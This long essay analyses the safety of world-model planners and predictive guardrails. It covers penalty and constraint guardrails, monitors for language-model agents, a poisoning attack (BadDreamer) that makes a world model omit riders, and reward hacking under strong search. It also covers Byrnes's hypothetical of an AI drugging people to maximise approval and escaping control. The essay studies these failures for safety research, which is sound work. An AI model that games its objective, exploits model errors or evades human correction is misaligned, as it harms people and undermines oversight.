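Newer planners are faster and depend less on human help. *LeWorldModel* (Maes, Le Lidec, LeCun and colleagues, 2026) describes a world model with only 15 million parameters, trained on a single graphics card in a few hours. The model makes a complete plan in under a second, up to 48 times as fast as a planner built on a large pretrained image network. The team tested it on four simulated tasks: pushing a block into position, moving a cube with a robot arm, reaching a target with a two-jointed arm and navigating between two rooms. It beat two comparable planners at pushing the block and reaching the target, but did worse than both at navigating between the rooms, the simplest task.

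Any cost based on learned representations can fail if the encoder gives every image the same representation. Prediction becomes trivial, but every predicted state then matches the goal, so the planner has no basis for choosing between plans. Maes and colleagues prevent this by adding a second term to the training objective, which keeps the representations spread out in a bell-shaped distribution. Their planner is still limited to short horizons.

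*Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) addresses that limit with a high-level search that picks subgoals and a low-level search that finds the movements to reach them. On a real robot arm, this two-level planner completed 70% of pick-and-place trials from a single photograph of the final result. The single-level V-JEPA 2 planner completed none under the same conditions, which shows how much its earlier success had depended on the extra photographs. A robot has to fetch an object before it can deliver it, which can mean first moving away from the final arrangement. A planner that looks one step ahead will reject such a move because it raises the cost.

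In October, LeCun and Balestriero (2026) reported a three-level planner in *H-JEPA*. In a simulated maze, it raised the success rate from 18% to 73% while using less computation than a single-level planner. They also compared its plans with recordings of real robots, but did not use it to control a robot. *LeWAM* (2026), another JEPA project from that month, searches with gradients, and its team ran it in simulation and on physical robots. *CARE-WM* (2026), from November, builds on LeWorldModel and still uses its cross-entropy search and its single cost, the distance to the goal.

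Other robotics groups combine planning with different kinds of control. The humanoid robot in *WB-RSI* (2026) starts from a small set of candidate actions. A program discards any that would leave the permitted workspace or that match a known failure, and a world model then predicts camera images for the rest. If no candidate passes the later checks, the program leaves the choice to a general-purpose AI model, which is the kind of decision-making that LeCun wants planners to replace.

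AMI Labs, LeCun's company, describes its agents as systems that search with a world model, but outsiders know little about how well they work. ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026), a summary of a TechCrunch article, uses AMI Labs as its main example of secrecy. In April, LeCun's slides listed health care, aerospace and finance among the company's intended markets, but the published planners push blocks, move cups and cross simulated mazes.

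### What "controllable" means in this design

People can control a planner in the sense that they can give it a new goal by changing its cost, without retraining it. In the worked example, suppose a nurse wants the robot to stop half a metre ahead instead of two. The three lowest-cost plans of the same six are now −0.3, 0.4 and 0.9 metres, so the next round centres on 0.33 metres. The world model's predictions have not changed. The V-JEPA 2 trials are good evidence for this narrow claim, since the team used the same weights for every task and changed only the photographs.

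LeCun's 2022 paper gives two reasons for specifying behaviour through an objective. Describing a goal is easier than programming a complete behaviour, and a fixed behaviour may fail when conditions change. If a trolley blocks the route by the wall, the hospital robot can search for another route without new instructions.

He contrasts this with fine-tuned language models. In his 2024 slides, he calls for systems that are controllable "by design, not by fine-tuning", and he faults agents built on language models for acting without predicting the consequences. Developers who fine-tune a model have to test whether the change carries over to situations the training examples did not cover. In a planner, however, a new cost term applies immediately to every state the world model predicts, including states in situations the designers never thought of.

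The contrast is real, but LeCun overstates it. Octo, the learned policy in the robot trials, also took its goal from a photograph, and a language model accepts a new task in its prompt, so neither needs retraining for each new goal. Language models that reason before they act can also write out the likely consequences of an action. The planner's advantage is that its program scores the predicted outcome of every candidate plan and must choose by that score. An instruction to a language model is one of many influences on its output, and no separate program ensures that the model follows it.

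Even with the right cost, a planner may fail at the task, as V-JEPA 2 did in three out of four attempts to grasp the box. People also need a way to express what they want as a cost. A photograph can show where the medicines should go, but not that the robot should avoid waking the patients. Assran and colleagues expect people will often prefer to state goals in language, and leave that to future work. A learned component would probably have to translate the words into a cost, and could mistranslate them.

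Because the planner starts a new search after each action, a new task cost takes effect in the next cycle, provided that nothing the system has done prevents people from changing it. LeCun said in 2019 that people must be able to update a machine's objectives whenever bad effects appear, but his 2022 design does not allow the intrinsic cost to be modified from outside. If designers made a mistake in the intrinsic cost, the rule that keeps the system from drifting would also keep people from correcting the mistake.

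## What guardrail costs can and cannot rule out

LeCun often describes guardrails as rules that a planner cannot break. When Geoffrey Hinton said that AI needs "maternal instincts", LeCun replied that this was a simplified version of his own idea. Crest Africa quotes him as saying that engineers should hardwire AI systems so that "the only actions they can take" serve the objectives people give them, subject to guardrails such as "don't run people over". But the planner in his slides minimizes a total cost, and each guardrail only adds to that total. Whether the planner could still run somebody over depends on how designers express the rule mathematically and on what the world model predicts.

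### Penalties, constraints and filters

Suppose a delivery robot can take a short route past a vase or a longer route that avoids it. The short route costs 10 in time and energy and has a 0.1 chance of breaking the vase. The safe route costs 16. The designers add a penalty w for a broken vase, and the planner minimizes the average cost:

```
short route:   10 + 0.1·w
safe route:    16
```

The planner takes the safe route only if the penalty w is more than 60. If the world model wrongly puts the chance of a breakage at 0.02, the short route's predicted cost falls to 10 + 0.02·w, and w has to exceed 300 before the planner takes the safe route. Designers who knew the true risk might set w at 100 and expect the robot to take the safe route, but it would take the short one, at a predicted cost of 12 and a true average cost of 20.

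The penalty must exceed the extra cost of the safe route divided by the predicted chance of harm, and the guardrail controls neither number. If a user marks the delivery as urgent and the task costs rise tenfold, to 100 and 160, the penalty must exceed 600 even when the prediction is right. LeCun's claim that no prompt can get round his guardrails is therefore true of a penalty only if the designers also limit how large the task cost can become.

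A hard constraint removes this trade. The program discards every plan it predicts will break the vase, then picks the plan with the lowest cost from the rest, so it rejects a predicted breakage however urgent the task is. But the constraint's effect depends on how the planner handles uncertainty. If the world model predicts only the most likely future, in which the vase survives, the constraint allows the short route. (A penalty of a million would fail too, because the planner would multiply it by zero.) If the planner checks every future it considers possible, the constraint blocks the short route, but it might also block every other plan, because in a real building almost any movement has some small chance of breaking something.

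LeCun's slides propose making guardrails immutable, which keeps anyone from changing the guardrail term but does not ensure that the chosen plan satisfies it. The slides also allow worst-case planning, which is stricter than averaging. The worst outcome of the short route has a cost of 10 + w, so any penalty w above 6 is enough to make the planner avoid that route, however unlikely a breakage is, as long as the planner considers a future in which one happens.

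Designers can instead limit the probability of harm, which engineers call a chance constraint. A 5% limit rules out the short route if the model's estimate of the risk is 10%, and allows it if the estimate is 2%. The period the limit covers also matters, because a robot that takes a 1% risk of breaking a vase on each of 100 independent trips has a 63% chance of breaking at least one.

*Towards Safe World Models*, an October 2026 survey by Wang, Zhang and colleagues, warns against confusing a chance constraint with a budget for average harm. Breaking one vase on one trip in ten causes the same average harm as breaking a hundred vases on one trip in a thousand, so a planner can meet the budget and still allow rare disasters.

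The table shows which route the planner would take under three of these rules.

| Rule | Model predicts a chance of 0.1 | Model predicts 0.02 | Breakage missing from the predicted futures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty of 100, average cost | Safe route | Short route | Short route |
| Chance of harm at most 5% | Safe route | Short route | Short route |
| Hard constraint on every predicted future | Safe route | Safe route | Short route |

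A safety filter works outside the planner. Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025), in *From Refusal to Recovery*, describe three parts: a monitor that judges each proposed action, a fallback policy that knows how to get out of trouble, and a rule for switching from the planner's action to the fallback. The monitor looks further than the next moment. A car five metres from a wall at motorway speed has not crashed, but no steering can save it. Control engineers express this with a value function:

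```
V(z) = the maximum over policies of [ the minimum over all future times t of m(s_t) ]
```

Here z is the system's internal representation of its situation, and m measures how far the world state s_t is from failure, with negative values for failure states. V is therefore the lowest value of m the system will reach if it does its best to avoid failure. The states where V is zero or more form the safe set. The filter keeps the system out of failure indefinitely, even if the planner's objective is bad, as long as the system starts in the safe set, V is exact, and the fallback works as calculated.

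Pandya and colleagues could only approximate V. They used reinforcement learning to train a small language model to steer a simulated vehicle past obstacles, based on written descriptions of the scene. When the fallback policy did all the driving, it reached the goal safely in 77.3% of runs and failed in 18.8%. A version that received the true positions instead of text reached the goal safely in 85.2% and failed in 13.2%. The text-based monitor also overestimated the fallback, flagging only 56% of the actions from which the fallback would fail to recover.

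The same experiments show that detecting danger is not enough. A guardrail that halted the simulation when it detected danger had the lowest failure rate, but it got no more vehicles to the goal, and a real car at speed cannot halt instantly. Combining its monitor, which looked only a short way ahead, with a good fallback policy hardly helped, because the warnings came too late for the vehicle to recover. The method also needs a reliable simulator for training and a fixed definition of failure, so people still have to specify in advance what counts as harm.

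### Three ways for a harm to get past a guardrail

Wang and colleagues reviewed 163 works and traced how errors spread through a system, from its training data to the records of its actions. They assign each failure to the earliest point where something safety-relevant went wrong. Applied to guardrail costs, this rule separates three failures that can lead to the same accident.

**Guardrail costs miss harms that the designers did not specify.** The delivery robot has a cost for broken vases but none for injured pets. Its world model correctly predicts that the robot will drive over a sleeping cat's tail, but the guardrail cost is still zero, so better prediction would not change the plan. Experiments on safe planning rarely reveal such gaps, because they count violations of the costs that the researchers chose. According to the survey, these results cannot show that the costs cover every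 hazard.

**The world model predicts the wrong state.** The designers did include vases, but the floor is wet, the wheels slip, and the robot ends up 20 centimetres from where the model predicted. General accuracy is a poor guide to this danger. The survey cites research in which a model's one-step prediction accuracy did not reliably indicate how well a planner performed with it.

An error in the model's estimate matters if it changes the robot's decision. With a penalty of 100, a model that estimates the chance of breakage at 0.07 instead of 0.1 gives the short route a cost of 17, so the robot still takes the safe route. At 0.05, the cost is 15, and the robot takes the short route. Averaging errors over thousands of harmless situations could easily hide the difference between these two models.

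A guardrail cost can miss a harm that the internal representation leaves out. The cost is computed from the numbers that the encoder produces. If those numbers are nearly the same for a cracked vase and an intact one, the cost can't distinguish them, even if the crack was visible to the camera. Wang and colleagues note that a representation can keep everything the task requires and still lose information needed for safety. LeCun wants his models to drop details that they cannot predict. That is sensible for the pattern of leaves on a tree, but the training objective doesn't separate unpredictable details that matter for safety from those that don't.

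These failures need different repairs. Engineers can add a cost term for cats, collect more data on wet floors, or retrain the encoder to register cracks, but each repair addresses only one of the problems. To choose the right one after an accident, they need records of what the system observed, predicted and scored. According to the survey, studies of real systems often lack such records, so researchers cannot tell whether the model, the cost function or the timing was at fault.

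An attacker can also cause wrong predictions. In BadDreamer, an attack the survey describes, the attackers added a rider to the opening of training videos but not to the rest of each video. A world model trained on these videos learned to leave visible riders out of its forecasts. In a planner with such a model, a guardrail against hitting riders would not penalize driving through one. LeCun's argument that a hostile prompt would have nothing to break covers attacks on the objective, but not attacks on the predictions the objective is applied to.

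### Tests of predictive guardrails in 2026

In 2026, several teams tested guardrails that predict the consequences of actions. Most of these guardrails were for language-model agents, which write emails, change files and use websites, so the experiments are indirect evidence about LeCun's planner. But they test whether predicting harm before acting reduces it.

*SafePred* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model as the world model. For each action the agent proposes, the model predicts the immediate change on the screen and the longer-term effect on the task, and lists any safety policies the action would violate. A program turns the list into a risk score and discards the action if it scores above a threshold. If every proposed action is discarded, the agent receives an explanation of the risk and revises its plan.

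With the guardrail, an agent based on GPT-4o complied with the policies in 99.0% of tasks on OS-Harm, a benchmark of computer tasks, up from 87.0%. On WASP, where attackers hide instructions in web pages, compliance rose from 54.8% to 97.6%. The agent also completed more tasks, so the guardrail was not just blocking everything.

The evidence for long-range foresight is weaker. On the OS-Harm tasks with delayed risks, the guardrail raised the agent's compliance from 93.2% to 100%, but the high starting rate left little room for improvement. Chen and colleagues traced the remaining failures to weak reasoning and to the quality of the written policies.

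*DreamGuard* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) replaced the slow language model with a small recurrent network that updates a compact summary of the agent's history. The network estimates whether the next action is dangerous in itself and whether danger has been building up over several steps, as when an agent finds a confidential file, moves it to a shared folder and later creates a public link. Each check takes about 25 milliseconds. On SafetyDrift, the benchmark that supplied its training data, the guardrail intervened before the first hazardous action in 96.3% of unsafe runs and raised false alarms in 3.7% of safe ones.

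The guardrail did less well on three other benchmarks, where it caught between 74% and 77% of unsafe runs. On one of them, AgentDojo, it also raised false alarms in 29.4% of safe runs. In a live test with a GPT-5.1 agent, it had a safety rate of 72.9% and preserved 90.4% of the agent's usefulness. Its alarm thresholds were set with a statistical method that limits false alarms on safe runs similar to the calibration data. The method does not limit missed hazards, and the AgentDojo result shows that the limit on false alarms can fail when runs differ from that data.

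Lin and colleagues also ran SafePred on their four benchmarks, where it caught only 14.7% to 37.5% of unsafe runs. These figures do not directly contradict Chen and colleagues' results, because a compliance rate also counts runs that would have been safe anyway. Still, SafePred's near-perfect compliance on two benchmarks did not predict how many unsafe runs it would catch on others.

The most thorough test came in November, when Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, compared three arrangements: an agent with no added predictions, an agent that could ask a world model for advice, and an agent whose actions had to pass a check based on the predictions. They tested four language models on digital office work and household tasks. In the table, the digital scores measure how well the agent kept to its permissions, from 0 to 100.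 The household scores are the percentage of tasks completed with safety confirmed.

| Agent | Digital: no prediction | Digital: advice | Digital: check | Household: no prediction | Household: advice | Household: check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 | 73.4 | 85.1 | 23.0 | 24.2 | 22.4 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 | 70.1 | 72.2 | 20.4 | 20.0 | 33.0 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 | 62.5 | 74.5 | 28.3 | 28.9 | 21.2 |
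| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 | 75.1 | 78.3 | 27.5 | 22.0 | 26.0 |

The compulsory check made all four agents safer on digital tasks, but only Gemini safer on household tasks. Advice alone had small and mixed effects. The check used about 6.3 times as many tokens as running without prediction on digital tasks, and 3.2 times as many on household tasks. With the check, GLM's score for completing digital tasks fell from 85.7 to 77.3.

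Zhao and colleagues then tested seven world models on recorded runs to find the reason. Several missed many more of the risky cases when they had to predict beyond the next action. Their overall accuracy stayed fairly high because most actions are harmless, so a model that labels every action safe is usually right.

In another experiment, the researchers altered the predictions given to Qwen. Replacing the real explanation with irrelevant text raised its safety score by a further 3.5 points and lowered task completion by 10.5 points. Inverting the predictions gave a safety score of 90.1, but task completion fell to 13.7. An agent that finishes almost nothing has few opportunities to break a rule, so some of the apparent benefit of prediction may come from interrupting the agent. The researchers also ran each proposed action in a separate copy of the environment and gave the agent the real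 result. Its safety score was 84.7, no better than with ordinary predictions, because the agent can't tell from the outcome of one step where later steps will lead.

LeCun's planner would avoid one of these problems, because its program must choose actions by their predicted scores, whereas a language model can ignore a warning. This is consistent with the finding that a compulsory check had more effect than advice on digital work. But the planner would also act on its wrong predictions, and the forecasts of distant risk were poor.

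### Byrnes on the intrinsic cost

All of these methods need someone to define harm. Steven Byrnes argues in *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2023) that nobody knows how to do this for the intrinsic cost, which is hard-wired in LeCun's 2022 design. He thinks the proposed terms for hunger, pain and curiosity would give a capable system reasons to escape human control. LeCun's paper has only a few phrases on the terms meant to make the system kind, such as finding human pain unpleasant.

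Byrnes tries to fill in the details. People watch video from the robot's cameras and rate each frame from 1 to 10 on whether people are nearby, whether they are joyful, whether they are praising the robot and whether anyone is in pain. Engineers train a network to predict a weighted average of the ratings, freeze it and install it in the cost module. He then imagines an AI that straps people into beds and keeps them on heroin drips, so that they thank it deliriously. The network might give this scene nearly perfect scores. Byrnes guesses that some failure of this kind is fairly likely, though he does not claim that the AI would do exactly this, and he sees no strong reason to expect the design to prevent it.

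The frozen network has to evaluate scenes unlike any that people rated, and the critic, which predicts future costs, has to evaluate plans unlike any the system has tried. Machine learning models struggle with unfamiliar inputs, and a planner makes this worse because it searches for plans with low predicted costs, which favors plans whose costs the two networks underestimate.

A commenter objected that LeCun's cost module would read the world model's internal variables instead of raw video. Byrnes agreed that this might help the frozen network with new scenes, but replied that variables people cannot interpret would be harder to label. He also asked how an immutable cost could work if the world model keeps learning. A number that once indicated an upright vase might later indicate something else, and the cost module would still treat it as an upright vase. Engineers could freeze the encoder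 too, but then it could not learn to recognise new hazards. They could instead retrain the cost module whenever the encoder changes, but the module would no longer be immutable.

The objection applies most strongly to costs that require judgement, such as distress or consent. It applies less strongly to limits on a robot arm's force or speed, which designers can state exactly and a simple separate controller can enforce at the motor without a world model. "Don't run people over" falls in between, because a robot can stop for an obstacle using only a distance sensor but needs a learned network to tell a person from a cardboard box.

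Byrnes also grants that engineers working with LeCun's design would know where the world model and the critic are stored and what each is for, which would give them more ways to intervene than a single undivided network would. He thinks the problem probably has a solution, since human brains produce kindness at least some of the time.

LeCun generally answers such doubts, as he did at the Munk Debate, by saying that engineers will improve safety gradually. He has written that nobody simply "solves" safety for turbojets, cars or rockets, and that reliability comes from continuous refinement. In a talk summarised in Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI*, he compared the risk from AI to the risk from aircraft, which careful engineering and regulation keep low. Byrnes would have researchers learn how to build an AI that cares about people before they perfect the planner, because otherwise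 they may first learn how to build a powerful AI that is indifferent to people.

Aviation also sets a demanding standard. Sifakis (2026), in *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems*, puts the acceptable failure rate for safety-critical systems at around one per 100 million hours of operation, and says that AI components alone cannot currently guarantee it. To be 95% confident of that rate by testing alone, engineers would need about 300 million hours without a failure, or more than three years of continuous operation for a fleet of 10,000 robots. A substantial change to the world model could force them to start again.

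Aircraft makers combine such tests with formal verification, backup systems and known operating limits. Sifakis contrasts systems built this way with AI systems whose behaviour emerges from millions of learned parameters. LeCun's separate modules would let engineers use some of the same methods, especially for simple limits on force and speed. Gradual refinement also requires people to notice what went wrong. A plane crash is hard to miss, but if a robot injures a cat and no cost term covers harm to cats, the robot's log records a guardrail cost of zero.

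## How stronger search exploits errors in the objective and the model

A planner can choose a bad plan even when its cost function and world model are accurate for almost every plan. It picks the plan with the best score, and a plan can score well because it is good or because the score is wrong. The more plans the search compares, the more likely it is to find one whose score is much too good. Researchers call this a Goodhart effect, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed that a measure stops being reliable once people make it a target.

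### Why the winning option is overrated

Suppose a program has to pick one of 100 options. Each has a true value, which the program cannot see, and a proxy score equal to the true value plus an error. The true values and the errors are independent, and both follow a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. The errors cancel out on average, since the proxy is as likely to underrate an option as to overrate it.

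The scores have a variance of 2, so their standard deviation is 1.41. The best of 100 draws from a bell curve lies on average 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner scores about 3.5. True value and error contribute equally to the variance, so on average each makes up half of the winner's score, and its true value is about 1.8. A program that selected by true value would have found an option worth about 2.5.

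Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the general formula for bell curves centred on zero:

```
expected true value = score × Var(true value) / (Var(true value) + Var(error))
```

Under this formula, a higher score always means a higher expected true value, so more search keeps helping. But the gap between the score and the expected true value also keeps growing.

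That changes if very large errors are more common than in a bell curve. Suppose the chance that an error exceeds x is 1/x² for any x above 1. The table compares the two cases.

| Options compared | Winner's score, bell-curve error | Winner's true value, bell-curve error | Winner's true value, heavy-tailed error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 0.3 |
| 10,000 | 5.4 | 2.7 | 0.03 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.9 | 3.4 | 0.003 |

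Among 10,000 options, the largest heavy-tailed error is around 100, while the best true value is about 3.9, so the search nearly always picks the option with the largest error. That error is unrelated to the option's true value, so on average the chosen option is hardly better than one picked at random.

All of this applies whatever kind of number the program maximizes. A program that picked actions by maximizing probabilities from Bengio's Predictor would also favor actions for which those probabilities were too high.

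### Objectives that leave something out

When errors are independent, search can at worst waste effort. It can do harm when whatever raises the score also lowers the true value. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves that this happens under certain conditions when an objective omits something people value, as the delivery robot's objective omitted cats.

One of their examples is a website that recommends posts. People care about four things: advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The total value is the sum of the four, and because users have limited attention, the squares of the four numbers cannot add up to more than 100. Suppose each starts at 5, for a total of 20. The designers can measure only revenue and engagement, so they tell the system to maximize those. The system raises each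 to about 7.1 and lets diversity and well-being fall to zero. Its score rises from 10 to 14.1, while the total value falls from 20 to 14.1.

The general argument assumes that people's utility rises with every attribute and that every attribute uses up some of a shared resource. If an attribute omitted from the objective is still above its minimum, the system can lower it slightly and use the freed resource to raise an attribute that counts towards its score. A system that settles on a final state must therefore have pushed every omitted attribute to its minimum.

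The theorem adds two conditions for the loss to exceed any given amount. First, pushing the world far enough in any direction must make it either impossible or worse than whatever level of utility one chooses. Second, at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall low enough. In the website example, the loss is limited because letting diversity fall below zero frees no more attention.

The theorem holds for every optimization method, but it describes only the end state of optimization, not how soon the losses begin. Its assumption of a shared resource is also strong. A hospital robot may be able to save time by making more noise, but it gains nothing by damaging the paintings on the wall. A more capable system could make more such trades, so the assumption fits powerful general-purpose systems better than the planners of 2026.

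Even a small error in a proxy reward can mean that the policy with the best proxy score never reaches the goal. In an example from *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025), an agent receives a reward of M for reaching a goal, but must then spend a very long time in an ordinary state. The proxy reward is correct except that it also gives M/20 for being at an intermediate state on the way. The best-scoring policy stays at the intermediate state, because M/20 at every step is a higher average reward than the agent would get by reaching the goal and then waiting.

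Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, asked how much information an objective must contain to be safe. They study fixed objectives that score only outcomes, and define a catastrophe as doing much worse than an agent that knows nothing. A robot with random weights falls over and lies there, whereas a superintelligent robot with a random objective would rearrange the world to suit it. Their bound is

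```
bits of information needed  ≥  D / p
```

where p is the highest chance that a capable agent could bring about any one particular outcome, averaged over the environments it might face. D grows as outcomes chosen by an arbitrary objective get worse relative to the safety threshold.

Whether the required number of bits is prohibitive, as Marklund and colleagues believe, depends on the values of D and p. On their scale, where the best outcome is worth 1, a safety threshold of 0.5 and a value of 0.001 for arbitrary objectives give a D of about 4 bits. If p is one in a billion, the bound is 4 billion bits, or 500 megabytes, which is a small dataset by current standards. They reach a far larger figure by supposing that describing a single outcome might take terabytes. Their main theorem also assumes that the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of any other. Real preferences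 have more pattern than that, though Marklund and colleagues argue that grouping similar outcomes would not help much.

### The curve of 2022

Gao and colleagues, then at OpenAI, measured how quickly the damage appears. Because human ratings are expensive, they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judgement and called its scores the gold reward. They then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, as proxies, using pairs of answers labelled by the larger model. Finally, they optimized a language model's answers against a proxy and recorded the gold reward.

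One of their methods was best-of-n sampling, with the proxy scoring the n answers. To measure how hard this optimizes, Gao and colleagues used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which expresses how far the distribution of chosen answers has moved from the model's ordinary answers:

```
KL = log n − (n − 1)/n
```

With the natural logarithm, the distance is 1.8 for 16 answers, 5.9 for 1,000 and 10.0 for 60,000. Each tenfold increase in the number of answers, n, adds only about 2.3, so best-of-n moves away from ordinary behaviour slowly as n grows.

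Writing d for the square root of this distance, they found that the gold reward R follows a simple curve:

```
R = d(α − βd)
```

The constants α and β depend on the proxy. The slope of the curve is α − 2βd, so the gold reward peaks at d = α/(2β), where it equals α²/(4β). If α were 1 and β were 0.25, the peak would come at d = 2, or about 150 answers. With more answers, the gold reward would fall while the proxy score kept rising, and at around 24 million answers the gold reward would be no better than for a single answer.

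Gao and colleagues fitted the curve to data for up to 1,000 answers and correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. Larger proxies had a smaller β, so they could withstand more search. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to answers unlike any in the proxy's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, for example, the proxy may reward length far beyond the point where it helps.

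The gold reward came from a network, so the experiment left out the gap between human ratings and what people really want. Gao and colleagues also warned that the curve might not hold for models able to manipulate the proxy deliberately, which theirs were too weak to do.

### Reward hacking at inference since 2025

The 2022 curve was a fit to one set of experiments. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, proved that best-of-n can deteriorate once n passes a threshold, even if the reward model's average error is small. They also proved a limit that applies to every method of choosing among sampled answers. In the worst case, the shortfall from the ideal answer is at least

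```
(1/4) × √(C × mean squared error)
```

where C measures how rarely the language model produces the ideal answers. If the ideal answer comes up once in 100 attempts, C is 100. A reward model with a mean squared error of 0.01, or a typical error of 0.1, can then cost a quarter of a point on a scale from 0 to 1. The reward model may be accurate on ordinary answers, but the search is looking for rare ones.

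In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) compare best-of-n to an auction in which the winner tends to be the bidder who most overestimated the item. They prove that as n grows, the true reward either keeps moving in one direction or reverses exactly once. Their name for the theorem, "Inevitability of Reward Hacking", is too strong, because the theorem also allows the true reward to rise throughout. Where a program can check an answer exactly, as with a formal proof, the proxy has almost no error and more samples help.

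Later experiments used questions with known answers instead of a gold model. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) had a small language model answer each question up to 512 times, and a reward model picked the answer it scored highest. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, accuracy peaked at 79.3% and fell to 71.5% with 512 answers. On a set of hard reasoning tasks, it fell from 17.3% to 1.7%. Both the language model and the reward model were weak by the standards of 2026, so the size of these drops is weak evidence about the best current systems.

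Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how hard a developer can safely search with a given amount of data. If M is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy and K is the KL distance, the true gain cannot exceed

```
σ × √( 2 × min( K, log(1 + 2pM) ) )
```

Here σ is the spread of true rewards, and p is the share of possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt. With 300,000 comparisons and a p of 1, the logarithm is about 13.3, so increasing the distance beyond 13.3 cannot raise this ceiling. More data raises it very slowly. The gain grows with the square root of the logarithm, so doubling it requires raising the number of comparisons to roughly the fourth power, for example from 1,000 to a trillion.

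Aouad and colleagues trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, and the best gold reward each one reached closely followed the predicted shape. For the smallest proxy, a plain logarithm fitted almost as well, so the evidence for slow growth is stronger than the evidence for the square root. A company cannot expect ten times as many ratings alone to make a learned objective safe under much stronger search.

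### Plans that work only in the model

A planner's search can also exploit errors in its world model. In *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, Tian, Wen and Li (2026) measured how often a search ends in a plan that works only in the model's forecasts. They compare such a plan to an adversarial example, such as an image that someone has altered until a classifier confidently mislabels it as a cat.

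Tian and colleagues tested published world models, including LeWorldModel, with the cross-entropy method, drawing 300 action sequences in each round and keeping the best 30. Benchmarks usually report only whether the robot succeeds in the end, but they ran the current plan in a simulator after every round to see whether further search improved it.

In the Wall task, an agent has to pass through a door into another room. The planner's plan solved 56% of 148 problems after 11 rounds, 39% after 30 and 28% after 60, even though the predicted cost fell the whole time. The final plan of the 30-round run failed on 52% of the problems that the planner had solved at some point during that run.

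They also compared candidate plans within the same round. After 10 rounds, 85% of the predicted difference in objective value between two plans was real. After 20 rounds, only 44% was real, so the search was choosing between plans mostly based on the model's errors.

The Wall result is extreme because the training data contained a fault. In the images, the agent moved two units for each unit of action, but the stored positions recorded only one. The model learned to underestimate movement by half, and the search exploited this error by selecting actions that were too large. The model's error on held-out data looked normal, so the usual check would not have revealed the fault. When Tian and colleagues retrained the model on corrected positions, the final plans solved 82% of the problems.

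Other tasks showed smaller losses. When LeWorldModel planned how a robot arm should move a cube, success fell from 68% to 64%, and the final plan failed on 16% of the problems that an earlier plan had solved. Across 13 combinations of model, task and planner, seven lost between 14% and 68% of the problems they had solved. The other six lost at most 8%, and two lost none. Stronger search is not always harmful, but a developer cannot tell from the predicted cost when it is. On Wall, that cost separated working plans from failing ones no better than chance.

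Replanning every few actions repairs much of the damage. On Wall, where the standard procedure also stops each search after 10 rounds, a second plan raised success to 88%. But replanning happens after the robot has acted, so it can't undo an injury. Guardrail costs, which these planners lacked, would have relied on the same wrong forecasts.

*Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (2025), which LeCun co-authored, describes the same problem in planners that follow gradients. The search drives the model into states that were rare or absent in its training data. The paper proposes collecting the planner's trajectories, correcting them and training the model on them. This requires a safe place to test what the planner's strange actions actually do.

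### Remedies and what they cost

Stopping the search early is the simplest remedy. Under Khalaf and colleagues' assumptions, the true reward changes direction at most once as n grows, so they could write a program that finds the best stopping point for best-of-n. But the program needs a sample of true rewards, which nobody has for a planner in an unfamiliar situation. A single stopping point also can't be best for every problem when the true reward peaks at different times on different problems. Tian and colleagues compared early stopping with other remedies, and the table gives the share of problems that the final plan solved without replanning.

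| Remedy | Wall | Moving a cube |
|---|---|---|
| None (30 rounds) | 39% | 64% |
| Three times as many candidates | 45% | 59% |
| Limiting actions to the range in the training data | 52% | 61% |
| Stopping early | 56% | 68% |
| Penalizing plans on which five models disagree | 61% | not tested |
| Checking actions against predicted states | 76% | 79% |

The last remedy uses a small network to infer the total action between two successive predicted states, and penalizes the plan if the inferred action differs from the planned one. The check added at most 3.1% to the planning time in these two tasks. However, it lowered the success rate of some planners that had worked well, from 67% to 52% on one block-pushing task. Developers therefore have to test a planner with the check before they know whether to use it.

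Another approach keeps the system close to ordinary behaviour by penalizing KL distance from it. Marklund and colleagues proved that with the right amount of pressure, even an objective containing very little information can produce better results than an uninformed agent. They call this Goldilocks' Law. The theorem shows that a suitable objective and pressure exist, but not how to find them. A system held close to what people already do is also unlikely to find a cure for cancer that nobody has thought of.

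A KL penalty also fails when errors are heavy-tailed, as Khalaf and colleagues point out, citing a 2024 paper by Thomas Kwa and others. If a system gives, once in a thousand answers, an answer that the original model would write once in a trillion attempts, its KL distance from the original model is only about 0.02. With the heavy-tailed errors in the earlier table, an answer that rare could have an error of a million, which would raise the average score by 1,000 without improving true value.

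Quantilizers, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016, limit the search differently. A quantilizer takes the plans that a trusted source of ordinary behaviour would produce, ranks them by score, and picks one at random from, say, the top 1%. It is then at most 100 times as likely as the trusted source to choose any given plan. If one in a million of the source's plans leads to disaster, at most one in 10,000 of the quantilizer's will, however badly the score misjudges disasters. In the bell-curve example, its choice would be worth about 1.9, slightly more than the best of 100.

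Best-of-100 has the same guarantee, since sampling 100 answers makes any answer at most 100 times as likely. The cross-entropy planner does not, because each round moves the whole search towards the plans that scored best in the previous round. The guarantee requires a trusted source that is already very safe, and it weakens as the selection gets stricter. Even a risk of one in 10,000 is high for a robot that makes thousands of plans a day.

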